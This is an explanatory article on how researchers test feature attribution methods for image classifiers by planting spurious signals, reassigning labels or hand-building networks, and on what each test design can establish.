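# Testing feature attribution methods on image classifiers with planted defects

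## Attribution maps and the defects they are meant to reveal

A feature attribution method scores each input feature of a machine learning model for its part in the model's output. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its input features are pixels, and their scores form a second picture, called an attribution map, saliency map or heatmap. Developers and researchers use these maps to look for faults, especially in classifiers that reach the right answer by relying on something irrelevant in the picture. Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups tested whether the maps work for this purpose. They put a known fault, called a planted defect, into a classifier's data, labels, weights or test images, then checked whether the maps showed it or people reading the maps noticed it.

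Much of the concern comes from medicine. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector whose decisions depended on the type of scanner. It also describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a trained knee-arthritis classifier, ready for hospital use, and does not know that it works by reading a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. Planted-defect tests measure whether attribution maps would alert her to this.

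### From a photograph to a map

A colour photograph of a husky in snow is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 150,528 numbers, written together as $x$. It computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, here "wolf" and "husky", and outputs the class with the highest score.

The scores depend on adjustable numbers inside the classifier, its parameters or weights $\theta$. Training sets them. The developer supplies images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a loss function $\ell$, which is large when the classifier's output disagrees with the label, and an optimisation procedure searches for the weights with the smallest total loss:

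$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

This expression doesn't specify which part of the picture the classifier should use. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow and no husky does, a rule that detects snow achieves as low a loss as a rule that detects wolves. The snow rule may also be easier to learn, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists a preference for simpler rules among the reasons classifiers take shortcuts.

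Snow is then a spurious signal, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the developer wants. The survey gives the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat.

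An attribution map of the husky photograph has one score for each of its 50,176 pixels. It is a post hoc explanation, meaning it is computed from an already trained classifier without changing it. Suppose the classifier has output "wolf", and the map is bright over the snow and dark over the dog. A reader would naturally conclude that the snow caused the error. That conclusion is sound only if the scores measure what the reader thinks they do, and the commonly used methods measure different things.

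### How the methods compute their scores

The oldest of them is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^{\top}x + b_c$, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

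$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The gradient measures how much a tiny change in a pixel would change the class score. A single backward pass through the network computes it. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the derivative at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart, and they proposed averaging the swings away. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and takes the mean of the resulting gradients:

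$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the sensitivity maps of many noisy copies of an image, so it measures average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood of that image. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

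Saturation is a different problem. Once a feature has pushed the score as high as it will go, a small change in that feature makes no difference, and the gradient is zero however much the feature mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, though the whole output is due to $x$. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual image:

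$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the change in output. With many pixels, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so Integrated Gradients measures each pixel's share of that difference. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however much it affects the output.

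Guided Backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. The ordinary gradient flows back through a unit only if that unit was active for the image. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative value on the way back:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

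Here $a^l$ is the unit's input on the forward pass, $R^{l+1}$ is the value arriving from the layer above, and $R^l$ is the value passed down. The result is a filtered gradient that keeps only paths of positive influence. Smilkov and colleagues found that the method's maps were the sharpest of those they compared, but were prone to failure on images with a uniform background.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

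$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Grad-CAM measures which regions contain patterns that raise the class score. The map is coarse. In a ResNet, the family of networks that most of the studies below use, the last grid for our husky photograph has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square 32 pixels wide.

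LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the network. They hide parts of the image and record what happens to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME, which first divides the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It then produces many copies $z$ of the picture with a random selection of patches greyed out, runs the classifier $f$ on each, and fits a simple linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain visible:

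$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. Each fitted weight in $w$ measures how much the presence of one patch raises the probability of the class near this image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain some classifiers' behavior, which matters for planted defects. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

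SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the classifier's output as the payoff. With $F$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

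$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the change in the output from adding feature $i$, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Fifty patches have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples some of them and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the fit approximates the Shapley values.

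Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when its contribution grows. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy, stresses that the proof applies only once someone has chosen the function $v$. For an image, that means deciding what should replace a missing patch. Researchers use both solid grey and the average of the neighbouring pixels, and the two can produce different maps.

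### Why people expected the maps to find faults

The usual check on a classifier is its accuracy on images held back from training. This check fails when the held-back images contain the same spurious signal as the training images. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) gives the example of a disease that is more common among the older patients in a dataset. A classifier may learn to recognise age instead of the disease, and it will score well on any test set with the same age pattern.

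A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular signal can test for this by comparing its output on images with and without the signal. But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) notes that nobody can realistically anticipate every artefact in a dataset. Attribution maps seemed to solve this problem, because the developer does not have to name the artefact beforehand. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this expectation with a set of chest X-rays in which most of the COVID-19 cases come from one hospital and contain its watermark. If a classifier exploits the watermark, its attribution map is expected to give that region an abnormally high score, and the reader would then conclude that the classifier relies on the watermark wherever it appears.

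The best-known demonstration is the wolf detector in the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, on features that Google's Inception network extracted from 20 photographs. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

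They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students judged the classifier first from its predictions alone, and then again after seeing LIME explanations for the same pictures. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

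The result encouraged the view that maps can expose a shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues cite it in their 2022 paper as part of the case for post hoc explanations. But the evidence is rather narrow. The two errors already pointed to snow, and nearly half of the students had named it before they saw any explanations. Snow is also large, visible and easy to describe. And the students never saw explanations of a sound classifier, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often they would have wrongly blamed the background.

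### The missing answer key

The wolf detector's makers had built the fault themselves, so they knew what the explanation ought to contain. No one knows this for an ordinary classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no ground truth against which to evaluate attribution maps, and they judged theirs by eye. When a map highlights the wrong thing, the attribution method may be at fault, or the classifier may really be using the wrong thing, and Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated the two.

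The definitions don't settle the matter either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number and limits the output all along the path. The Shapley calculation gives each variable one half because the output stays at zero until both variables have changed from their baseline values. Both answers follow correctly from their definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either one is somewhat subjective.

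Researchers have tried to evaluate maps without a correct map to compare against. One way is to measure agreement with human judgement, for instance the share of the score that falls inside a box drawn around the object. This rewards maps that look reasonable, so for the snow-based wolf detector it would give a map that highlights the animal a higher score than a correct map that highlights the snow. Another way is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can fail when either of two features is enough for the prediction, because removing one changes nothing and the test counts it as useless. Deletion also produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

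Zhou and colleagues observe that the spurious correlations people want the maps to find in natural data are "by definition, unknown". Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a defect of their choice. They confirm that the defect has had its intended effect, which for a spurious signal means showing that the classifier relies on it. They then compute the maps and compare them with what the defect implies they should show. If the only usable clue in the training images is a tag in the lower left corner, a correct map has its high scores in that corner.

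Some defects, such as wrong labels or reset weights, have no specific region of the image where they should appear. To study these, experimenters compare the maps of a faulty classifier with those of a sound one on the same images. They often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, or a rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. If the two sets of maps are nearly the same, a person who sees only the faulty classifier's maps is unlikely to notice the defect.

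Planting defects makes the test somewhat less realistic. An artefact that a researcher pastes into a picture may be simpler and more sharply bounded than those that arise in data collection. Failure on planted defects is therefore good reason to doubt a method, but success is evidence only about defects of the kind planted.

### Where a defect can enter

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) define a bug as contamination in learning or prediction that causes a classifier to give incorrect outputs or to learn associations that lead to errors. They sort bugs by where they enter. Learning minimises a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ over training images $X$ and labels $Y$, and prediction applies the trained classifier to a new image, $y_{\text{test}} = f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$. Bugs can therefore enter through the training data,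 the weights $\theta$ or the test image.

| Category | Defect tested | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | Spurious signal in the training images | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{spurious artefact}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
| Data contamination | Wrong training labels | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{wrong label}}; \theta)$ |
| Model contamination | Weights reset to their initial values | $f_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x_{\text{test}})$ |
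| Test-time contamination | Input unlike the training data (out of distribution, OOD) | $f_\theta(x_{\text{OOD}})$ |

A training set in which every bird appears against a blue sky is an example of data contamination, since the classifier can learn to treat sky as a sign of a bird. Model contamination can occur when a programming error resets some of the weights after training. This category includes the sanity checks for attribution maps that Adebayo and other co-workers published in 2018. Test-time contamination can occur when a hospital prepares its X-rays differently from the images used in training.

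Developers need attribution maps more for some of these defects than for others. Resetting the weights ruins a classifier's accuracy, which an ordinary test will show. A spurious signal can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it, so a working attribution method would be most useful for this defect, which has also received the most attention.

### Four studies that recur

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues covers all three categories. For the data defects, it uses a classifier that separates birds from dogs, with the birds pasted onto sky and the dogs onto bamboo forest to create a spurious background. In another experiment, 54 people used attribution maps to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale.

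Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of easily confused bird species. They then altered the pictures of one class with a watermark, a blur, a change of brightness, a shift of hue or pixel noise, so that only the alteration could predict the label. They scored each map by its attribution share (Attr%), the fraction of its total absolute attribution that falls inside the altered region.

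In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues studied the engineer's situation, in which the person reading the maps does not know what the spurious signal is. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand and knee X-rays and in pictures of dogs. They tested attribution maps and two other kinds of post hoc explanation, one based on user-defined concepts and one that ranks training examples by influence. They also ran a study with 200 participants.

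Sun and colleagues studied the diagnosis of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from chest X-rays. They added a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive training images, and kept the same proportion in the test images so that the fault could not be detected from accuracy. They tested five post hoc methods and Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its decisions on its own attribution maps.

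## Planting a spurious signal and showing that the classifier relies on it

A planted signal can serve as an answer key only if the trained classifier relies on it. Training doesn't guarantee this, since the signal is one of many features that could lower the loss. The attribution map can't be used to confirm it, because the map is what is being tested. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a photographer's watermark in the attribution map of a classifier that separated cars from horses, and found that the watermark was specific to one class. *Feature salience* (2026) recounts that these two observations together made a powerful case that maps reveal shortcuts, but it disputes the inference. It argues that maps highlight features because they are salient, whether or not they help with the task. If so, a map could highlight a watermark even if the classifier ignored it.

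Experimenters therefore need evidence of reliance that doesn't come from the attribution maps. They can test the classifier on specially prepared images, or arrange the training data so that no other feature predicts the label.

### Birds on sky, dogs in bamboo

For their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues assembled 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds, and used 4,300 of each for training. Both source collections include segmentation masks, which mark the outline of each animal, so they could cut the animals out and paste them onto the sky and bamboo backgrounds. They then trained a small network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers.

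To check what the classifier had learned, Adebayo and colleagues showed it pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. It labelled 97 per cent of these according to the background, "bird" for sky and "dog" for bamboo. Its accuracy was also 97 per cent when the animals were pasted back onto their usual backgrounds. They concluded that the classifier had learned the spurious association. Their ideal attribution map for this classifier gives all of the score to the background and none to the animal.

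Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the same data and found that it did well on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone. This undermines the ideal map, because the 97 per cent result shows that the background is enough to produce the right answer, but not whether the classifier uses the animal as well.

A made-up rule shows how both results can hold at once. Let $s$ be 1 if the picture contains sky and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if it contains a bird and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier outputs "bird" whenever

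$$3s + 2b > 1$$

and "dog" in all other cases. An empty sky gives 3, so the answer is "bird". Empty bamboo gives 0, so the answer is "dog". The rule is therefore perfect on backgrounds. A bird cut out and placed on a blank canvas gives 2, which is also "bird", and a dog on a blank canvas gives 0. The rule is perfect on animals too. For a bird on sky the total is 5, of which the bird contributes 2, and a map that left the bird dark would be wrong.

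Zhou and colleagues raise a further problem. The ideal map of a dog in bamboo is bright everywhere except for a dog-shaped hole. The edge of that hole is the dog's contour, so the background still contains information about the dog, and a classifier that recognised dogs by their contour might produce a similar map.

The 2020 design still has some use despite these objections. The background clearly matters to the classifier, so a map that left it dark would be wrong under any interpretation. But the design doesn't establish how the score should be divided between background and animal, so we can't use it to determine whether some brightness on the animal is an error.

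### A tag, a stripe or a blur in one class

Pictures in which the object and background cues conflict, such as a dog against the sky, are more informative than those in which the cues agree. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) use such conflicts to measure how much a classifier relies on the spurious signal.

They used three tasks. The first was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, from infancy to post-puberty, with 12,282 training images. The second was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, with 5,778 training images. The third was to recognise ten breeds of dog. The planted tag read "MGH". The tag, the stripes and the background blur each appeared with only one class, called the spurious aligned class, which was pre-puberty for the hands and grade 2 for the knees.

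Adebayo and colleagues describe the planting with a spurious contamination function:

$$\mathrm{SCF}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{S}$$

The function takes an image from $\mathcal{X}$, its label from $\mathcal{Y}$ and a signal from the set $\mathcal{C}$, and returns an example for the contaminated training set $\mathcal{S}$. In the hand task, it pastes the tag onto every pre-puberty X-ray and leaves the other four classes unchanged. The classifier is then trained on $\mathcal{S}$ as usual.

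The labels remain correct throughout, so the classifier could in principle ignore the tag and learn to read hands. To find out whether it did, the experimenters compute a spurious score. They take images without the signal that the classifier does not assign to the aligned class $j$, add the signal $c$ to each of them, and count how many move into class $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(\theta) = P\Big(\arg\max f_\theta\big(\mathrm{SCF}(x, y, c)\big) = j \;\Big|\; \arg\max f_\theta(x) \neq j\Big)$$

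The experimenters paste the signal onto images of the other classes, which they never did in training. A classifier counts as a spurious model if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals. It counts as a normal model only if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and every class, which means fifteen scores in the hand task.

Suppose a classifier assigns 40 of the hand dataset's 200 test images to pre-puberty. The experimenters add the tag to the other 160, and 144 of them change to pre-puberty. The spurious score is $144/160 = 0.90$, so the classifier is a spurious model. If only 8 had changed, the score would have been 0.05, low enough for a normal model if the other fourteen scores were also below 0.1. If 72 had changed, the score would have been 0.45, and the classifier would have belonged to neither group. The comparison therefore covers only the extremes, and a classifier found in practice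 may well fall between them.

The score is good evidence that the signal causes the change in prediction, because only the signal differs between the two versions of each image. The same tag changes the normal models' predictions for fewer than a tenth of their images, so the effect is not just a response to any bright object pasted onto an X-ray. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, makes its comparison within a single classifier. It takes texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests, and measures how often the classifier gives the suggested label anyway. The cue passes the screening only if this rate is significantly higher than when the cue is absent.

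A classifier with a high spurious score may still use other parts of the image. Four of the five classes in the hand task have no tag, so the classifier must learn something about hands to tell them apart. When it sees a tagged pre-puberty hand, the bones may well add to the score for that class. Adebayo and colleagues define the correct map as one that gives relevance only to the tag, but this definition is best treated as an approximation.

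Removing the signal shows whether the classifier has learned any other way to recognize the class, which complements adding the signal to see whether it is enough to produce that class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch on training images of sheep and then tested the classifier on sheep without the patch. The classifier frequently classified them as cows, and its accuracy on sheep fell as the share of training sheep images with the patch rose.

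### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

Zhou and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the classifier relied on the planted signal without having to test it on altered pictures afterwards. They doubted that planting an easy cue would ensure this, because a cue that looks easy to a person may not be easy for a network. Earlier research had found, for example, that image networks rely heavily on texture. They therefore made the original contents of the pictures useless for predicting the label.

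For each of their easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, they collected 1,200 photographs from Flickr. They then kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it to the other species with probability $1 - r$. The flip does not depend on anything in the picture, so it limits how accurate a classifier can be by looking at the bird.

The limit is easy to derive. Let $y$ be the original label and $\hat{y}$ the reassigned one, each either 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the original label is 1, given everything visible in the unaltered picture. The new label can be 1 because the old one was 1 and stayed, or because the old one was 0 and flipped:

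$$P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid x) = rq + (1 - r)(1 - q)$$

As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, this expression goes from $1 - r$ to $r$, and the probability that $\hat{y} = 0$ goes the opposite way. Neither label can therefore have a probability above the larger of the two numbers. A classifier that always picks the likelier label can do no better than

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

If $r$ is 0.8, a classifier that uses only the original contents of the images can reach at most 80 per cent accuracy. If $r$ is 0.5, the labels are random and the limit is 50 per cent. With more than two classes, the experimenters use a table $R_{ij}$ of the probabilities that label $i$ becomes label $j$, and the limit is the largest entry.

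Zhou and colleagues alter the pictures only after this step, according to the new labels. In the main experiment they alter every picture of the positive class and leave the negative class unchanged. A classifier that detects the alteration can reach 100 per cent accuracy. If a classifier's expected accuracy is above $p^*$, it must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the picture could raise its accuracy that high.

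Expected accuracy is an average over all possible pictures, whereas a real test set is finite and a classifier might get lucky. Zhou and colleagues bound the luck with the binomial distribution. On $N$ test images, the probability that a classifier limited to $p^*$ reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more is at most

$$\sum_{n = \lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1 - p^*)^{N-n}$$

Each of their species pairs has 200 test images. Take a classifier that gets 190 of them right when the labels are coin tosses. The sum becomes

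$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\, 0.5^{200} \approx \frac{2.4 \times 10^{16}}{1.6 \times 10^{60}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-44}$$

so luck is out of the question. A weaker result would prove much less. A guesser gets 110 or more right out of 200 about 9 per cent of the time, and an accuracy of 55 per cent would therefore be poor evidence that a classifier had found the alteration. The high threshold matters too when the original labels retain some value. With $r = 0.8$, the chance of reaching 190 without the alteration is still only about one in a billion.

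Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers with $r = 0.5$, each starting from random weights. The main comparison of attribution methods uses only the 70 per cent of them that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Features outside the altered region might still occasionally cause such a classifier to err, but the experimenters estimate that this accounts for at most 5 per cent of errors.

In a further 120 runs, they raised $r$ in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the species became more and more useful again. Beyond 0.5 there is no single correct division of credit between the bird and the alteration. As one reasonable standard, Zhou and colleagues treat the altered region and the rest of the picture as two players in a Shapley calculation, with accuracy as the payoff. Consider a perfect classifier, and let $a$ be the accuracy it would have with the original contents alone, which is at most $r$. With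 no information its accuracy is 0.5, and with the altered region it is 1, whether or not the rest is available. The two Shapley values are then

$$v_{\text{altered}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a)\big], \qquad v_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

They add up to 0.5, so the altered region's share is $1.5 - a$, which is at least $1.5 - r$. That share should be 100 per cent at $r = 0.5$ and at least 70 per cent at $r = 0.8$.

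### When the absence of a mark is evidence

A classifier can learn as much from a missing planted mark as from a present one. If every positive picture has a watermark in a particular rectangle near the edge, an empty rectangle means that the picture is negative. The correct map of a negative picture then highlights that rectangle, even if it contains only sky.

Zhou and colleagues handle this by defining the region in advance. Let $m_l$ be one of the possible alterations, including the blank one that changes nothing, and let $q(m_l, x)$ be the picture after the alteration. The effective region of $m_l$ is the set of pixels it changes, and the joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the alterations in use:

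$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}, \qquad \phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

Their watermark consists of the letters "IMG" and four random digits. It appears at a random place within a rectangle, so the region covers the whole rectangle. They compute the attribution share over the joint region for every picture, with or without the mark.

The difference matters most when both classes have marks. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A classifier may use only the top edge and predict "negative" when there is no watermark there. A map that highlights the top edge of a negative picture is then correct, even though that picture's watermark is at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations, including the 2020 one, often counted only the region altered for the class in question as correct, so they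 could have marked correct maps as wrong.

The design firmly establishes what a classifier relies on, but in a situation that a developer would rarely meet. With $r = 0.5$, half of the birds have the wrong species name, so there is no real task left to learn. A hospital's data would contain both signs of the disease and the tag, and the classifier would probably use some of each.

### Chest X-rays with more or less contamination

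Sun and colleagues kept the real task, using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and varied how well a planted signal predicted the label. They raised the share of positive images with a signal in steps from 0 to 100 per cent and left the negative images clean. They modelled the signals on real artefacts. The bright vertical lines resemble those that foreign material in the light path can cause, and the slanting obstruction copies one they had noticed in many CheXpert images.

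The classifiers' AUC rose with contamination, reaching almost 1 at 100 per cent. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Since the test images had the same proportion of signals as the training images, Sun and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the classifiers increasingly relied on the signal.

A rise in AUC is evidence about the classifier as a whole. At 20 per cent contamination, the classifier may use the tag for some patients and the heart for others, and the AUC doesn't show which maps should highlight the tag. Sun and colleagues therefore tested each image with and without the signal, and kept it only if the predicted class changed. They evaluated up to 100 such images in each setting.

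The filter is strict because it keeps only images whose predicted label changes when the tag is added. Suppose the classifier outputs "cardiomegaly" above a probability of 0.5. An image that goes from 0.41 to 0.62 when the tag is added passes the filter. An image that goes from 0.58 to 0.93 fails because it was already above the threshold, even though the tag raised its probability more. The signal decided the outcome in all the remaining images, so it is fair to require a map to show the signal.

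In some settings with 100 per cent contamination, the signal changed no image's predicted class, so no images passed the filter and Sun and colleagues had no results to report. This is odd, because these classifiers should depend on the signal most. One possible explanation is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal could raise every positive image's score above every negative one's without moving any score across the cut-off. The filter also suits classifiers trained on clean data poorly. Sun and colleagues expect a good map from these classifiers to ignore the signal, but the filter keeps only images whose prediction the signal changed, perhaps because an obstruction hid part of the heart. A map that highlighted the signal in those images would be justified.

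More recent work varies the contamination rate in finer steps. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at eleven rates from 0 to 100 per cent and tests whether the attributions change along with an accuracy gap that reflects how much the classifier relies on the shortcut.

### What passing each check guarantees

We can compare the four designs using the made-up rule from the bird example. Let $s$ now stand for any planted signal and $b$ for the genuine feature. The classifier outputs the target class whenever $3s + 2b > 1$. It uses both cues, and either is enough on its own.

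| Design | Result for the two-cue classifier | What passing establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds alone, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | Passes with 100% accuracy | The signal is enough to produce the class |
| Spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | Scores 1.0 and counts as a spurious model | The signal usually overrides the evidence for another class |
| Label reassignment, Zhou and colleagues | Reaches 75% accuracy and misses the 95% threshold | The classifier's accuracy comes from the altered region |
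| Prediction-flip filter, Sun and colleagues | Keeps images without the genuine feature and drops those with it | The signal decided the prediction for this image |

The figure of 75 per cent follows from the labels when $r = 0.5$. The classifier gets all the positive images right because they all carry the signal. The negative images don't carry it, but half of them contain the genuine feature, and the classifier wrongly calls those positive. It could do better only if it stopped using the genuine feature, so label reassignment is the only one of the four designs that rules out a classifier with mixed reliance.

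This affects how much of a poor result can be blamed on the attribution method. If the map of a tagged hand puts a third of its score on the bones, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the bones. But if the map of a relabelled tern puts a third of its score outside the joint effective region, the error is mostly the method's. This makes it hard to blame the classifier for Zhou and colleagues' finding that no method consistently kept its score inside the region. A map that misses the signal altogether is a failure in any of the four designs.

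### Networks and pictures with the answer fixed in advance

Even when label reassignment confines the classifier to a region, the classifier may use only part of that region, such as one letter of the watermark. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designed data can never fully determine what a trained network uses, since many networks can reach the same accuracy with different information.

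Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network learned to tell the images apart perfectly. They then tested it on the central and edge objects separately. It was right every time on the edge objects but only half the time on the central ones, no better than guessing. A map that highlighted the large central shape would have looked sensible but been wrong. A training set of two images is an extreme case, but it shows that perfect accuracy doesn't imply that a network relies on the intended features.

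Their remedy is to set the network's weights by hand. In the main version, the pictures contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. The network has to recognise exact colour values, which it does with ReLU units. For a whole number $v$, the unit

$$I_{>i}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(v - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - i - 1)\big)$$

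is 1 if $v$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such units gives a detector for a single number, $I_N(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(v) - I_{>N}(v))$. With $N = 5$, an input of 5 gives $1 - 0 = 1$, and an input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$. A colour detector combines three of these, one each for red, green and blue:

$$C(r, g, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Three matches give 1, and two or fewer give 0. Later layers add up the detections for each colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore contributes equally, so the correct attribution map is known pixel by pixel. The signs are also known, because pixels of a rival colour count against the class.

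Zhang and colleagues use the network as a test that can show that a method fails but cannot prove that it works. Attribution methods are usually claimed to work for any network of a given type, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. Integrated Gradients, for instance, passed when its baseline was the true background colour but failed with the usual black baseline, although the two colours were nearly the same.

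Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to test the practice of evaluating maps by changing pixels and watching the output. One such procedure, called insertion, involves revealing pixels in order of importance. Its ranking of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking. When they made the network respond erratically to colours outside its design, as trained networks tend to do with unfamiliar input, the correlation fell to 0.02.

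The obvious weakness is that nobody uses networks like this. One of them is comparable in size to a small trained network, with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, but it counts coloured pixels by an explicit recipe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully resemble a trained network. A method could fail here because of a peculiarity of the recipe and still do reasonably well on ordinary classifiers.

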